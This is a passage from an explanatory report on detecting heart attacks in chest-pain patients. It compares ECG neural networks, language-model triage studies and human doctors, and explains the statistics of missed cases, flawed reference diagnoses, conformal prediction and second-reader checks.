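A smaller Italian study falls between these extremes. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that doctors in Bolzano enrolled 1,490 people with suspected ACS but no ST elevation, and ran a smartphone ECG program alongside normal care. The program flagged 108 people, 91 of them correctly, and missed 27 people with occlusions. The society says the program was right in 84% of cases, which is the share of its alarms that were correct, compared with 42% for human interpretation. The 42% matches the share of people sent for angiography who had occlusions (118 of 283). On that reading, doctors were less selective than the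 program but eventually found all 118, including the 27 it missed.

| Study | Patients | Had the target disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2,523 activations | 82% | 94% | 51% | 90% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 304 activations | 61% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| US registry, American College of Cardiology | 1,032 activations | 58% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
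| Bolzano, European Society of Cardiology | 1,490 with suspected ACS, no ST elevation | 8% | 77% | 99% | 84% |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24,511 with chest pain | 1.9% | 52% | 99% | 51% |

The 51% specificity for Sharkey and colleagues is based on everyone without a culprit artery. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the studies defined the disease differently. Choi and colleagues note that the same program can look more or less sensitive depending on how much blood can still flow through an artery that counts as occluded.

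### What happens when doctors see the result

In the American and Swedish studies, researchers applied the network to old tracings, and no doctor treating the patients saw its output. The results therefore measure the network's errors but not how doctors would have responded to its advice. In Sweden, most patients who wrongly met the STEMI criteria did not get emergency treatment for a STEMI, so doctors had evidently discounted the pattern. They might also discount a network's alarms, including the correct ones, or accept its mistakes.

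Old records also don't always show who had a blocked artery, because some patients never have an angiogram and a clot can dissolve before one is done. Lindow and colleagues classified many cases partly by how high the troponin had risen.

Their data on delays suggest that doctors and software may not reliably catch each other's errors. Among people with an occlusion who had an angiogram, the median wait was 2.8 hours if the network had flagged their ECG and 19 hours if it had not. The doctors had not seen the network's results, so they were apparently responding to some of the same signs, or to patients who looked sicker. Doctors were also slow to treat most of the occlusions that the network missed. An alert could still have helped, because only 21 of the 243 people the network correctly flagged had an angiogram within 90 minutes.

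A human check looked more promising in the Midwestern study. A cardiologist reread the ECGs of the 128 people with a culprit artery whom the network had missed, and found a pattern that justified activating the team in 81 of them. But somebody had already activated the team for all of these patients, so a human had already recognised the danger.

Only a trial can measure the effect on treatment, and there have been few. Choi and colleagues describe ARISE, a randomised trial with 43,234 participants that tested software alerts for STEMI. Patients in the alert group had their arteries opened sooner, but the main analysis covered only 137 emergency patients with a STEMI at a single centre. Fewer people in the alert group died of heart disease, though the trial's investigators caution that the alerts may not be the reason.

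DIFOCCULT-3 is a trial of the occlusion approach in Turkey. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes it as an open-label study at 18 sites. *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) explains that the trial assigned cardiologists, rather than individual patients, to one of two approaches. Each of the 6,007 patients received the approach of the team on duty. One group followed the usual STEMI rules. The other looked actively for blocked arteries, using their own judgement, Queen of Hearts and heart ultrasound.

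Among patients without diagnostic ST elevation, the occlusion approach identified 811 of 1,274 blocked arteries, or 64%, with a specificity of 80%. In the other group, the guideline criteria for high-risk patients identified about 7%. The published counts and percentages don't agree exactly, but the discrepancies are far too small to explain the difference between the groups. Doctors who were looking for occlusions still missed more than a third of them, even with the help of a network and an ultrasound machine. The trial can't separate the network's contribution from that of the ultrasound or the doctors' greater suspicion.

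According to Powerful Medical, the occlusion approach cut the time from ECG to treatment by nearly five hours for people with a blocked artery and no typical ST elevation. The company also reports better blood flow after treatment and better recovery of the heart's pumping movement. Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised Queen of Hearts to detect heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist. The main outcome of DIFOCCULT-3 is how many patients die or return to hospital within a year. The company expected that result in 2026, but it does not appear to have been published by early December.

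## How do language models judge chest pain and other emergencies?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and returns text, whereas an ECG network takes in a tracing and returns a score. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next words, then train it further to give useful answers. It can take a case in almost any form, from a hospital record to a message someone types at midnight. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, and about seven in ten of those conversations happen outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

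When the 58-year-old man with tightness behind his breastbone asks a chatbot whether he needs to go to hospital, the model can't see that he is pale and sweating. It can't take his smoking into account unless he mentions it, the chatbot asks, or it already has his records. If he adds that his wife thinks it's heartburn, the model processes her opinion as text along with his symptoms, which can make a reassuring answer more likely. The answer also depends on the instructions sent with his message, including whether the model must pick one option from a list or can write a paragraph, so he can get different advice for the same condition.

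### ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran from 9 to 11 January. They logged the underlying model as a "thinking" version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote each of 30 clinical scenarios twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with measurements such as vital signs and blood results. For each of these 60 vignettes (short cases), the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

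The team ran every vignette under 16 conditions, which combined four variables: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the message included someone else's remark about the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians had accepted only one level of urgency as correct for half of the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

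In cases with only one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses (65%) for people who could have stayed at home, so greater caution alone would not have fixed both problems.

The 52% comes from only two illnesses. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. On 27 January the team tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often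 real emergencies get the wrong advice.

The test also provides little evidence about heart attacks, since none of the scenarios was a confirmed heart attack, although the torn aorta did cause sudden, tearing chest pain. Two heart scenarios had a single correct answer. One was harmless palpitations, for which the correct advice was to stay at home, and the other was new chest pain on exertion, for which it was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the chatbot's 64 responses to these two scenarios, 22 were over-triaged and none were under-triaged. But half of the 64 concerned the palpitations, where under-triage was impossible because staying at home was the least urgent option.

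A remark from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms made a difference only in the borderline cases. The advice differed from the chatbot's baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with the remark and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it. Only 21 of these 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the remark seems to have made the advice less stable without clearly making it less cautious. Almost all of the borderline advice stayed within the range that the physicians had accepted. Race and gender had no detectable effect, but there were too few errors to rule one out.

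### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

The prompts in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first. In the reports the journal published, one reviewer did not find these prompts representative of what a patient would write and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The same reviewer objected that four emergency vignettes were a small basis for the main claim, and pointed out that the 16 conditions had barely changed most answers, so the team had not really tested the chatbot 960 times. Another reviewer thought people in a real emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

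The researchers replied that they needed fixed wording to isolate the effect of each change. They added the forced choice to their limitations. They also argued that real messages are less complete than their vignettes, so the true error rate was unlikely to be lower.

OpenAI raised an objection similar to the reviewers'. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which the company designed for conversations with follow-up questions. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of users had access and that OpenAI was still improving the product. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes an earlier company statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That is a reason not to rely on it, but people with symptoms will still ask it for advice.

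In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompts affected the results. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table gives the results for the four vignettes that the 52% figure is based on.

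| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The answers behind the 50% were less alarming than the figure, which looks like a replication of the Mount Sinai result. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. Two language models graded the free-text answers and often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models gave a new answer in each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how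 the graders scored it.

An earlier experiment with a different asthma case found the opposite effect of format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. This undermines the argument that the Mount Sinai figure is a minimum, because changing the format can raise or lower the measured error rate.

Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send that patient to the emergency department. The clinician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought a same-day visit was defensible for someone who could still speak in full sentences. That view is more persuasive for the version of the case that gives only symptoms. The other version adds low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which are signs of impending respiratory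 failure. With the original prompt, the six other models chose the emergency department for that patient in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16.

### OpenEvidence and a hospital's own policy

OpenEvidence is a language-model tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 960 prompts on it. It under-triaged in eight of the 64 emergency responses (12.5%), and all eight were for vignettes without measurements. It over-triaged in 68% of the responses for people who could have stayed at home. Remarks from other people had no detectable effect.

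The study's title suggests OpenEvidence missed fewer emergencies by being more cautious. But its over-triage rate was close to ChatGPT Health's 65%, so it seems to have separated emergencies from harmless cases somewhat better. Part of the comparison is uncertain because OpenEvidence declined to choose a triage level in 65 responses, which the 68% excludes. All of them were for less urgent cases without measurements. The emergencies also covered only the same two illnesses.

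A study of chest pain found that OpenEvidence erred in the opposite direction. In *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026) asked several systems where the patient should go in 21 real and 10 invented cases from one hospital. The options formed a five-step scale from discharge to intensive care or the catheterisation laboratory. An emergency physician set the reference answers using the hospital's chest pain policy, and a second physician agreed on 30 of the 31.

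Without the hospital's policy, GPT-5.5 recommended too high a level of care in 22 cases and too low a level in three. It recommended a heart-monitored bed or intensive care for 77% of the patients, compared with 26% for the physician. Agreement with the physician improved in three other set-ups, where the researchers supplied the policy and the 2021 US chest pain guideline, but the remaining errors tended towards too little care. When GPT-5.5 received all the cases in one batch, its recommendations were too high in six cases and too low in 14. OpenEvidence's errors also tended towards too little care.

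Most of this under-triage came from recommending an observation pathway that the hospital did not have, so some of these errors may reflect a mismatch between the model's options and the hospital's rather than a failure to recognize that a patient was in danger. Lutz and colleagues recommend restricting a model to the places where the hospital can send patients. The study's 31 cases are too few to show how often any of these systems would send home someone having a heart attack. But the study shows that a hospital can reverse the direction of a model's errors by changing the documents it supplies, so a safety test without those documents may not apply to the version that doctors use.

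### When members of the public supply the symptoms

In an Oxford-led experiment, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either a language model or their usual resources. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Ranji explains in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the models gave accurate diagnoses and advice when they received the scenarios directly, but were far less accurate when people supplied the information. Some users left out details or misread the first answer. The models sometimes focused on a single term or responded differently to similar descriptions. Healthcare Brew reports that users in an earlier UK study of general-purpose models got the wrong triage advice most of the time.

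That result raises doubts about OpenAI's defence that a conversation would fill the gaps. A conversation can give the model missing information, but the model also has to use it. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models do so in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026). They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, written conversations between a nurse and a patient and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5 at several points. They measured accuracy with a form of kappa that penalises answers more the further they are from the correct level.

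The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on finished records. Every model scored lower at every point in the conversations, and seeing more of the conversation did not significantly improve the scores. Deleting the opening exchanges, in which the patient explains why they came, changed the scores throughout, while deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. In the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could measure, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six between the opening exchanges and the end.

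The conversations contained the necessary evidence. Three clinicians read 50 of them and scored between 0.89 and 0.94 when they could wait as long as they liked before choosing a level. Under the same rules, the best model scored 0.30, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22. The clinicians tended to wait for later exchanges, while most models answered early. Answering early could be dangerous for someone who first describes "indigestion" and only later mentions that the pain started while climbing stairs.

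But language models wrote most of the conversations, including those 50. The models being tested had extended reasoning turned off in the main tests, and turning it on did not help most of them. They also could not choose what the nurse asked, so the study can't show how well ChatGPT Health would do if it asked its own questions.

### OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians

The best evidence in favour of language models comes from real emergency records. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) took the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital as they stood at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor had examined them, and when they were admitted. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded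 the lists without being told their source, and could almost never tell whether a list came from a physician or the model. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Record available up to | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
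| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. The records were as messy as real ones usually are, which makes this a stronger test than one based on invented cases. In a separate exercise, an earlier version, o1-preview, was also much better than clinicians at estimating the probability of poor blood supply to the heart after a test result.

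In some ways, though, the task was easier than diagnosing a patient. A list of five diagnoses can include the right one in last place. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* quotes Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, who objected that the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time. The two physicians specialized in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. They also had to work from the same text as the model, without seeing the patient, which removed one of a doctor's main advantages.

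The choice of patients matters even more for chest pain. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with 79 patients, reports that the hospital had admitted everyone in the sample to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. The study therefore can't show whether o1 would have recognised who could safely go home. It may also have left out many people with heart attacks, if the hospital sent them to cardiologists instead.

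The written record leaves out how distressed a patient looks and sounds. It contains a radiologist's description of a scan but not the scan itself. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* also makes the point about the patient's appearance. It quotes Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who noted that the study did not show which patients the model diagnosed worst.

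Unlike a message from home, the triage records in Boston also included a nurse's note, an urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis. A professional had already decided which facts mattered and put them into medical language. That may explain much of the contrast with the Oxford experiment, in which the models did well until members of the public had to select and describe the facts themselves.

### High averages and missed emergencies

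In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), a model starts with the triage record of a real patient with chest pain, orders examinations and tests one at a time, and decides when to give a diagnosis. Ten models that anyone can download, including Qwen3.8-27B from 2026, worked through 400 cases. In 139 of these, the main diagnosis was a condition that needed fast treatment, such as a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a torn aorta.

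Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average score and was right in about half of the 400 cases, but it missed 42 of the 139 dangerous diagnoses (30%). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a slightly lower average score and missed 34 (24%), the fewest of any model. The worst missed 63 (45%). The eight-case difference between the two leading models could be due to chance, but a hospital that chose between them by average score would have picked the one that missed more dangerous diagnoses.

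Many errors came from relying on a single test result. When the models missed a heart attack, they had typically seen only one of three available troponin results. Stopping at the 58-year-old man's low first troponin could have led to the same mistake. In other cases, a negative troponin led models to call unstable angina non-cardiac pain, or to stop before ordering the scan that would have shown a clot or a torn aorta. Better test ordering would not have prevented all the errors, because in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed when it received the whole record at once. Adding an image of the ECG hardly changed the scores.

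These miss rates are not comparable with the 1.5% to 2% of heart attacks that doctors miss by sending patients home. All of Wu and colleagues' patients were ill enough to be admitted, and a wrong main diagnosis counted as a miss even if treatment in the emergency department would have been similar. A closer comparison is the study in which 25.6% of people admitted with heart attacks had an admitting diagnosis other than ACS. Four Chinese emergency physicians tried 307 of the 400 cases and missed 34% of the dangerous diagnoses, with individual rates from 26% to 50%. They worked from machine translations in an unfamiliar program, so their results are a poor guide to how they would do at the bedside.

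The studies suggest that language models have fairly high average accuracy when a clinician has written the record, but they are much less reassuring about dangerous misses. o1-preview was clearly better than doctors at explaining its reasoning, but not at identifying the diagnoses that doctors most need to consider. Brodeur and colleagues found that, at first assessment, it listed a median of 92% of these "cannot-miss" conditions, which was not significantly more than doctors did. More caution could reduce the misses, but it could also lead to more unnecessary tests. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports Brodeur's warning that AI already tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good.

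Newer models may do better. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models identified as tested in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Wu and colleagues used one of those stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only to grade the answers. The results for o1 and ChatGPT Health are even older, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cautions that the chatbot's performance may change with updates.

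A missed emergency would matter less if the model reported low confidence in its answer. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict which answers to the same vignette were wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught none of these errors.

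## Could anyone show that a system makes no errors?

Some tests end without a missed case. In *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Queen of Hearts on the ECGs of 451 people whom emergency doctors at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York State had suspected of having an occlusion heart attack (OMI). The ECGs of 88 patients met the STEMI criteria, and the network found all 68 of the OMIs in that group.

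The network missed none of the heart attacks in that group, but its true miss rate may not be zero. A network that misses one in every 100 such heart attacks would still detect 68 in a row about half the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system's true missed-case rate is *p*. Its chance of catching any one heart attack is 1 − *p*, and its chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if the cases are independent. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

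(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a given complication. For smaller groups, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* derives an exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

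For 68 heart attacks with no misses, both versions give an upper limit of about 4% on the miss rate. A network that misses 4% of heart attacks like these would catch all 68 about 6% of the time, which is slightly too often to rule out that miss rate.

The same setting also flagged four of the 20 patients who met the STEMI criteria but had no OMI, a false-alarm rate of 20% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 44%).

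The network's error-free result also depends on which alarms and patients Hellerman and colleagues counted. The network labels each finding as low, medium or high confidence, and the 68 out of 68 is based on both medium- and high-confidence alarms. With only high-confidence alarms counted, it missed two of the 68 and wrongly flagged two of the 20. Of the other 363 patients, whose ECGs did not meet the STEMI criteria, 74 had an OMI. The network missed 13 of them when medium- and high-confidence alarms were counted, and seven when low-confidence alarms were counted too.

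Another 23 patients died before doctors had enough information to tell whether they had an OMI. The study excluded these patients, and nobody knows how many OMIs the network would have missed among them.

### How many heart attacks would a proof take?

By the same rule, a system has to catch about 300 heart attacks without a miss to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. Researchers have to enrol many more people with chest pain to find that many. *Copeptin*, a review of another blood marker, describes a German hospital where 10.2% of 3,954 emergency patients with chest pain had a heart attack. In the Swedish study of Queen of Hearts, 1.9% had an occlusion heart attack.

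| Limit on the missed-case rate | Heart attacks without a miss | Chest pain patients at a 10% base rate | Chest pain patients at a 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 | 15,800 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 158,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

These numbers are minimums because they assume the system misses nothing. A single miss raises the number of heart attacks needed to support a 1% limit from 300 to about 475. Even a system with a true missed-case rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would miss at least one of 300 heart attacks about a quarter of the time.

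A large study can establish a 1% limit. The Swedish study included 467 occlusion heart attacks from five emergency departments over two years, which would have been enough if the network had missed none. At that pace, those departments would need about 13 years to collect the 3,000 required for a 0.1% limit.

A system with a good overall result can also do badly for one group of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as age and sex. At Stony Brook, about a third of all the patients were women. If the same was true of the 68 people with an OMI, the network missed none of about 23 women, a result that would be compatible with a true missed-case rate of 12% in women.

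To prove a 1% limit separately for younger men, older men, younger women and older women, researchers would need 300 heart attacks in each group, or 1,200 in total. If the groups were the same size, that would mean 12,000 chest pain patients at a 10% base rate and about 63,000 at 1.9%. Small groups require far more patients. If, say, only one heart attack in 20 occurs in people with a pacemaker, researchers would need 6,000 heart attacks to find 300 in that group, which means more than 300,000 chest pain patients at the lower base rate.

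### An answer key with its own mistakes

All these calculations assume that researchers know who had a heart attack. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, by Mills, Newby and colleagues, acknowledges that no gold standard for the diagnosis is independent of troponin. Experts set the troponin limit at the level that only one healthy person in 100 exceeds, because they can't check which value best separates people who had heart attacks from people who didn't. When researchers test a program that relies on troponin, the diagnoses they compare it with also rely on troponin, so both may contain the same mistakes.

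Sepsis, a stroke or strenuous exercise can also raise troponin above the limit, and antibodies in the blood can produce a high reading in someone whose heart is uninjured. Mills and colleagues report that half of people with kidney disease and raised troponin have an injury to the heart muscle that is not an infarction. They also report that when troponin indicates a new injury but the ECG shows no ST elevation, later scans reveal a different diagnosis in about one patient in 20. If a hospital doesn't do those scans, the answer key may still list these patients as having had heart attacks.

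The definition of myocardial infarction also changes. A 2026 version replaced the one from 2018, and the American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) lists more consistent diagnosis among the update's aims. Even a more consistent definition can change existing patients' diagnoses. The old "type 2" infarction covered patients whose hearts were short of oxygen because of another illness, along with some whose coronary artery had torn or gone into spasm. *Implications of a new clinical classification of acute myocardial infarction* applied a classification similar to the 2026 one to patients with a type 2 diagnosis. One in four were reclassified as having spontaneous infarctions, and almost half as having no infarction. A program that had flagged all these patients as having infarctions would have been right every time under the old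 definition but wrong almost half the time under the new classification.

Experts also disagree about individual patients. In *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I and Clinical Risk Scores in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, two cardiologists reviewed each case using all the test results and 30 days of follow-up, and a third settled their disagreements. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 for the most common type of heart attack. In *Independent Predictors of Repeat Emergency Room Presentations*, two clinicians judged return visits by people with raised blood markers. They agreed in 85% of cases on whether the patient had had a heart attack, with a kappa of 0.58.

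For one group of patients in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, a second cardiologist reviewed every diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (ACS) but only 10% of the other cases. If the first cardiologist mistook a heart attack for something harmless, there was a 90% chance that no one reviewed the diagnosis. Checking reference diagnoses this way is better at removing false heart attacks than at finding missed ones, which matter most for a claim that a program misses no heart attacks.

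Patients who go home are even harder to classify. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. In this report's first table, the HEART score cleared 405 people and missed four. If researchers could not trace 2% of those 405, eight patients would have unknown outcomes, twice the number of known misses. Even careful follow-up would miss some heart attacks. Mills and colleagues say that MRI scans find signs of an earlier, unrecognised heart attack in about one in five people over 70, and that some of these people had sought help at the time without getting the diagnosis. Most people presumed to have died of a heart attack never have an autopsy.

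Even a small error rate in the key makes a very low missed-case rate impossible to demonstrate. Suppose the key is wrong about 1% of the 1,000 patients in the first table, recording one of the 100 people with ACS as free of it and nine of the 900 others as having it. The key then lists 108 cases, of which 99 are real. A flawless program would flag only the 100 people who have ACS, so it would appear to have missed nine of the 108 cases, or 8%, and to have an overall accuracy of 99%. At a base rate of 1.9%, the same program would appear to miss about a third of all cases.

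A flawless program would show a missed-case rate below 1% only if the key wrongly listed no more than one of the 900 people without ACS as having it. A program that scored 100% against the original key would have repeated all ten of the key's mistakes, including sending home someone with ACS.

Researchers can recheck the cases where the program and the key disagree. That would probably correct some of the nine apparent misses, but it would not uncover mistakes that the program and the key share.

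### Why the proof expires

An error-free record applies only to the patients, equipment and software that produced it. Hellerman and colleagues warn that Queen of Hearts may perform differently in hospitals with different ECG systems, patients or ways of sorting patients. Its sensitivity differed greatly between Houston and Sweden, which supports their warning.

Troponin tests are another source of change because manufacturers have not standardised them. Mills and colleagues caution that a cut-off for the rise between two samples can't be transferred from one test to another. If a hospital changes supplier without updating its software, the program will apply the old test's cut-off to the new test's results.

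Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. The 2026 definition includes proposed new diagnosis codes, which the World Health Organization was still reviewing when the definition was published. When a hospital adopts new codes, a program that reads past diagnoses may stop recognising some of them. An audit that counts heart attacks by code could show a sudden rise or fall even though the patients are the same.

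Test results from an older version of the software may not apply after an update. Developers can run the new version on stored ECGs in an afternoon, which should reveal any large loss of accuracy. But if they keep adjusting the software until it does well on the same 300 heart attacks, making no errors on those cases becomes much weaker evidence of how it will do on the next 300.

Hospitals can keep monitoring a system after they start using it, and some changes show up quickly. If the system normally flags 60% of patients and begins to flag 75%, staff can notice within weeks, without waiting for final diagnoses. The same goes for missing data or a change in the patients' average age. Staff can tell from these signs that something has changed, but not whether the system is missing more heart attacks.

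A rise in misses takes much longer to detect. Suppose a hospital sees 500 heart attacks a year and its system misses 1% of them, or five. The hospital investigates if it counts ten or more misses in a year, which would happen by chance about once in 30 years at that rate. If the true miss rate doubled to 2%, the hospital would have only a 54% chance of counting ten or more misses in the following year. This assumes that it learns of every miss, including those in patients who went to another hospital or died at home.

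False alarms are easier to monitor because the hospital already has the records. Gibson and colleagues compared activations of the emergency artery-opening team in Montreal before and after the hospital introduced a communication app. Outside working hours, needless call-outs fell from 8.7% to 4.4% of activations. But the hospital had also changed who could activate the team, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the app from that of the new rule. Their data did not include all patients with chest pain, so they could not tell whether the hospital had begun to miss more heart attacks.

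### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that limits how often the set leaves out the right diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital has 999 past patients with known diagnoses and will accept a 5% error rate. For each patient, it calculates a misfit score, which measures how badly the correct diagnosis fitted the program's output. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as its cut-off. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off. The result may be "ACS", "not ACS", both or occasionally neither. If the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, the correct diagnosis's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a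 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the hospital keeps the correct diagnosis. This holds however good or bad the program is.

The guarantee covers the average across patients, not each individual or group. An error rate of 5% allows 50 errors in 1,000 patients, and all 50 could be among the 100 people with ACS. The system would then miss half of them and still meet its guarantee.

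A hospital can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off using only past patients who had ACS. For a 1% missed-case rate, the method needs as few as 99 of them, compared with 300 under the rule of three, but its guarantee is weaker because the 1% is an average over many hospitals that each set a cut-off this way. With 99 cases, more than a third of those hospitals would have a true missed-case rate above 1%, and about one in 20 would have one above 3%.

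The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the old ones, so it no longer holds when the population, the troponin test or the software changes. It covers how often the method's output includes the diagnosis in the answer key, even when that diagnosis is wrong. If a hospital sets the permitted error rate to zero, the method has to include both "ACS" and "not ACS" for every patient, which doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

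## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

No test can prove that a program makes no errors, so hospitals count on clinicians to catch the ones that remain. In theory, a second check can catch most of them. Suppose a program and a doctor each miss 5% of people with ACS, and an alarm from either one keeps the patient in hospital. If their errors are independent, both will miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of these patients. Together they would send home one in 400 people with ACS, compared with one in 20 for the program alone.

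But a patient who is hard for the program to diagnose is often hard for the doctor too. Let *a* be the program's missed-case rate, *b* the doctor's, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the two miss exactly the same patients. The share of people with ACS whom both miss is

*ab* + *ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

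If the doctor and the program each miss 5% of cases, the share that both miss is 0.25% plus 4.75% times the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 2.6% of cases, or about one in 38. The doctor then catches fewer than half of the cases the program misses, despite catching 95% of all cases.

If a patient is flagged whenever either the program or the doctor raises an alarm, there are also more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 180 (20%) of the 900 people without ACS, together they wrongly flag 324 people if their errors are independent and 252 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Part of the benefit of a second check therefore comes from flagging more people, as a lower cut-off would.

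A human reviewer can usually cancel an alarm as well as raise one. In the first table, if a reviewer caught two of the four patients the HEART score missed but cancelled two of its 96 correct alarms, four patients would still be missed.

### Patients who fool both

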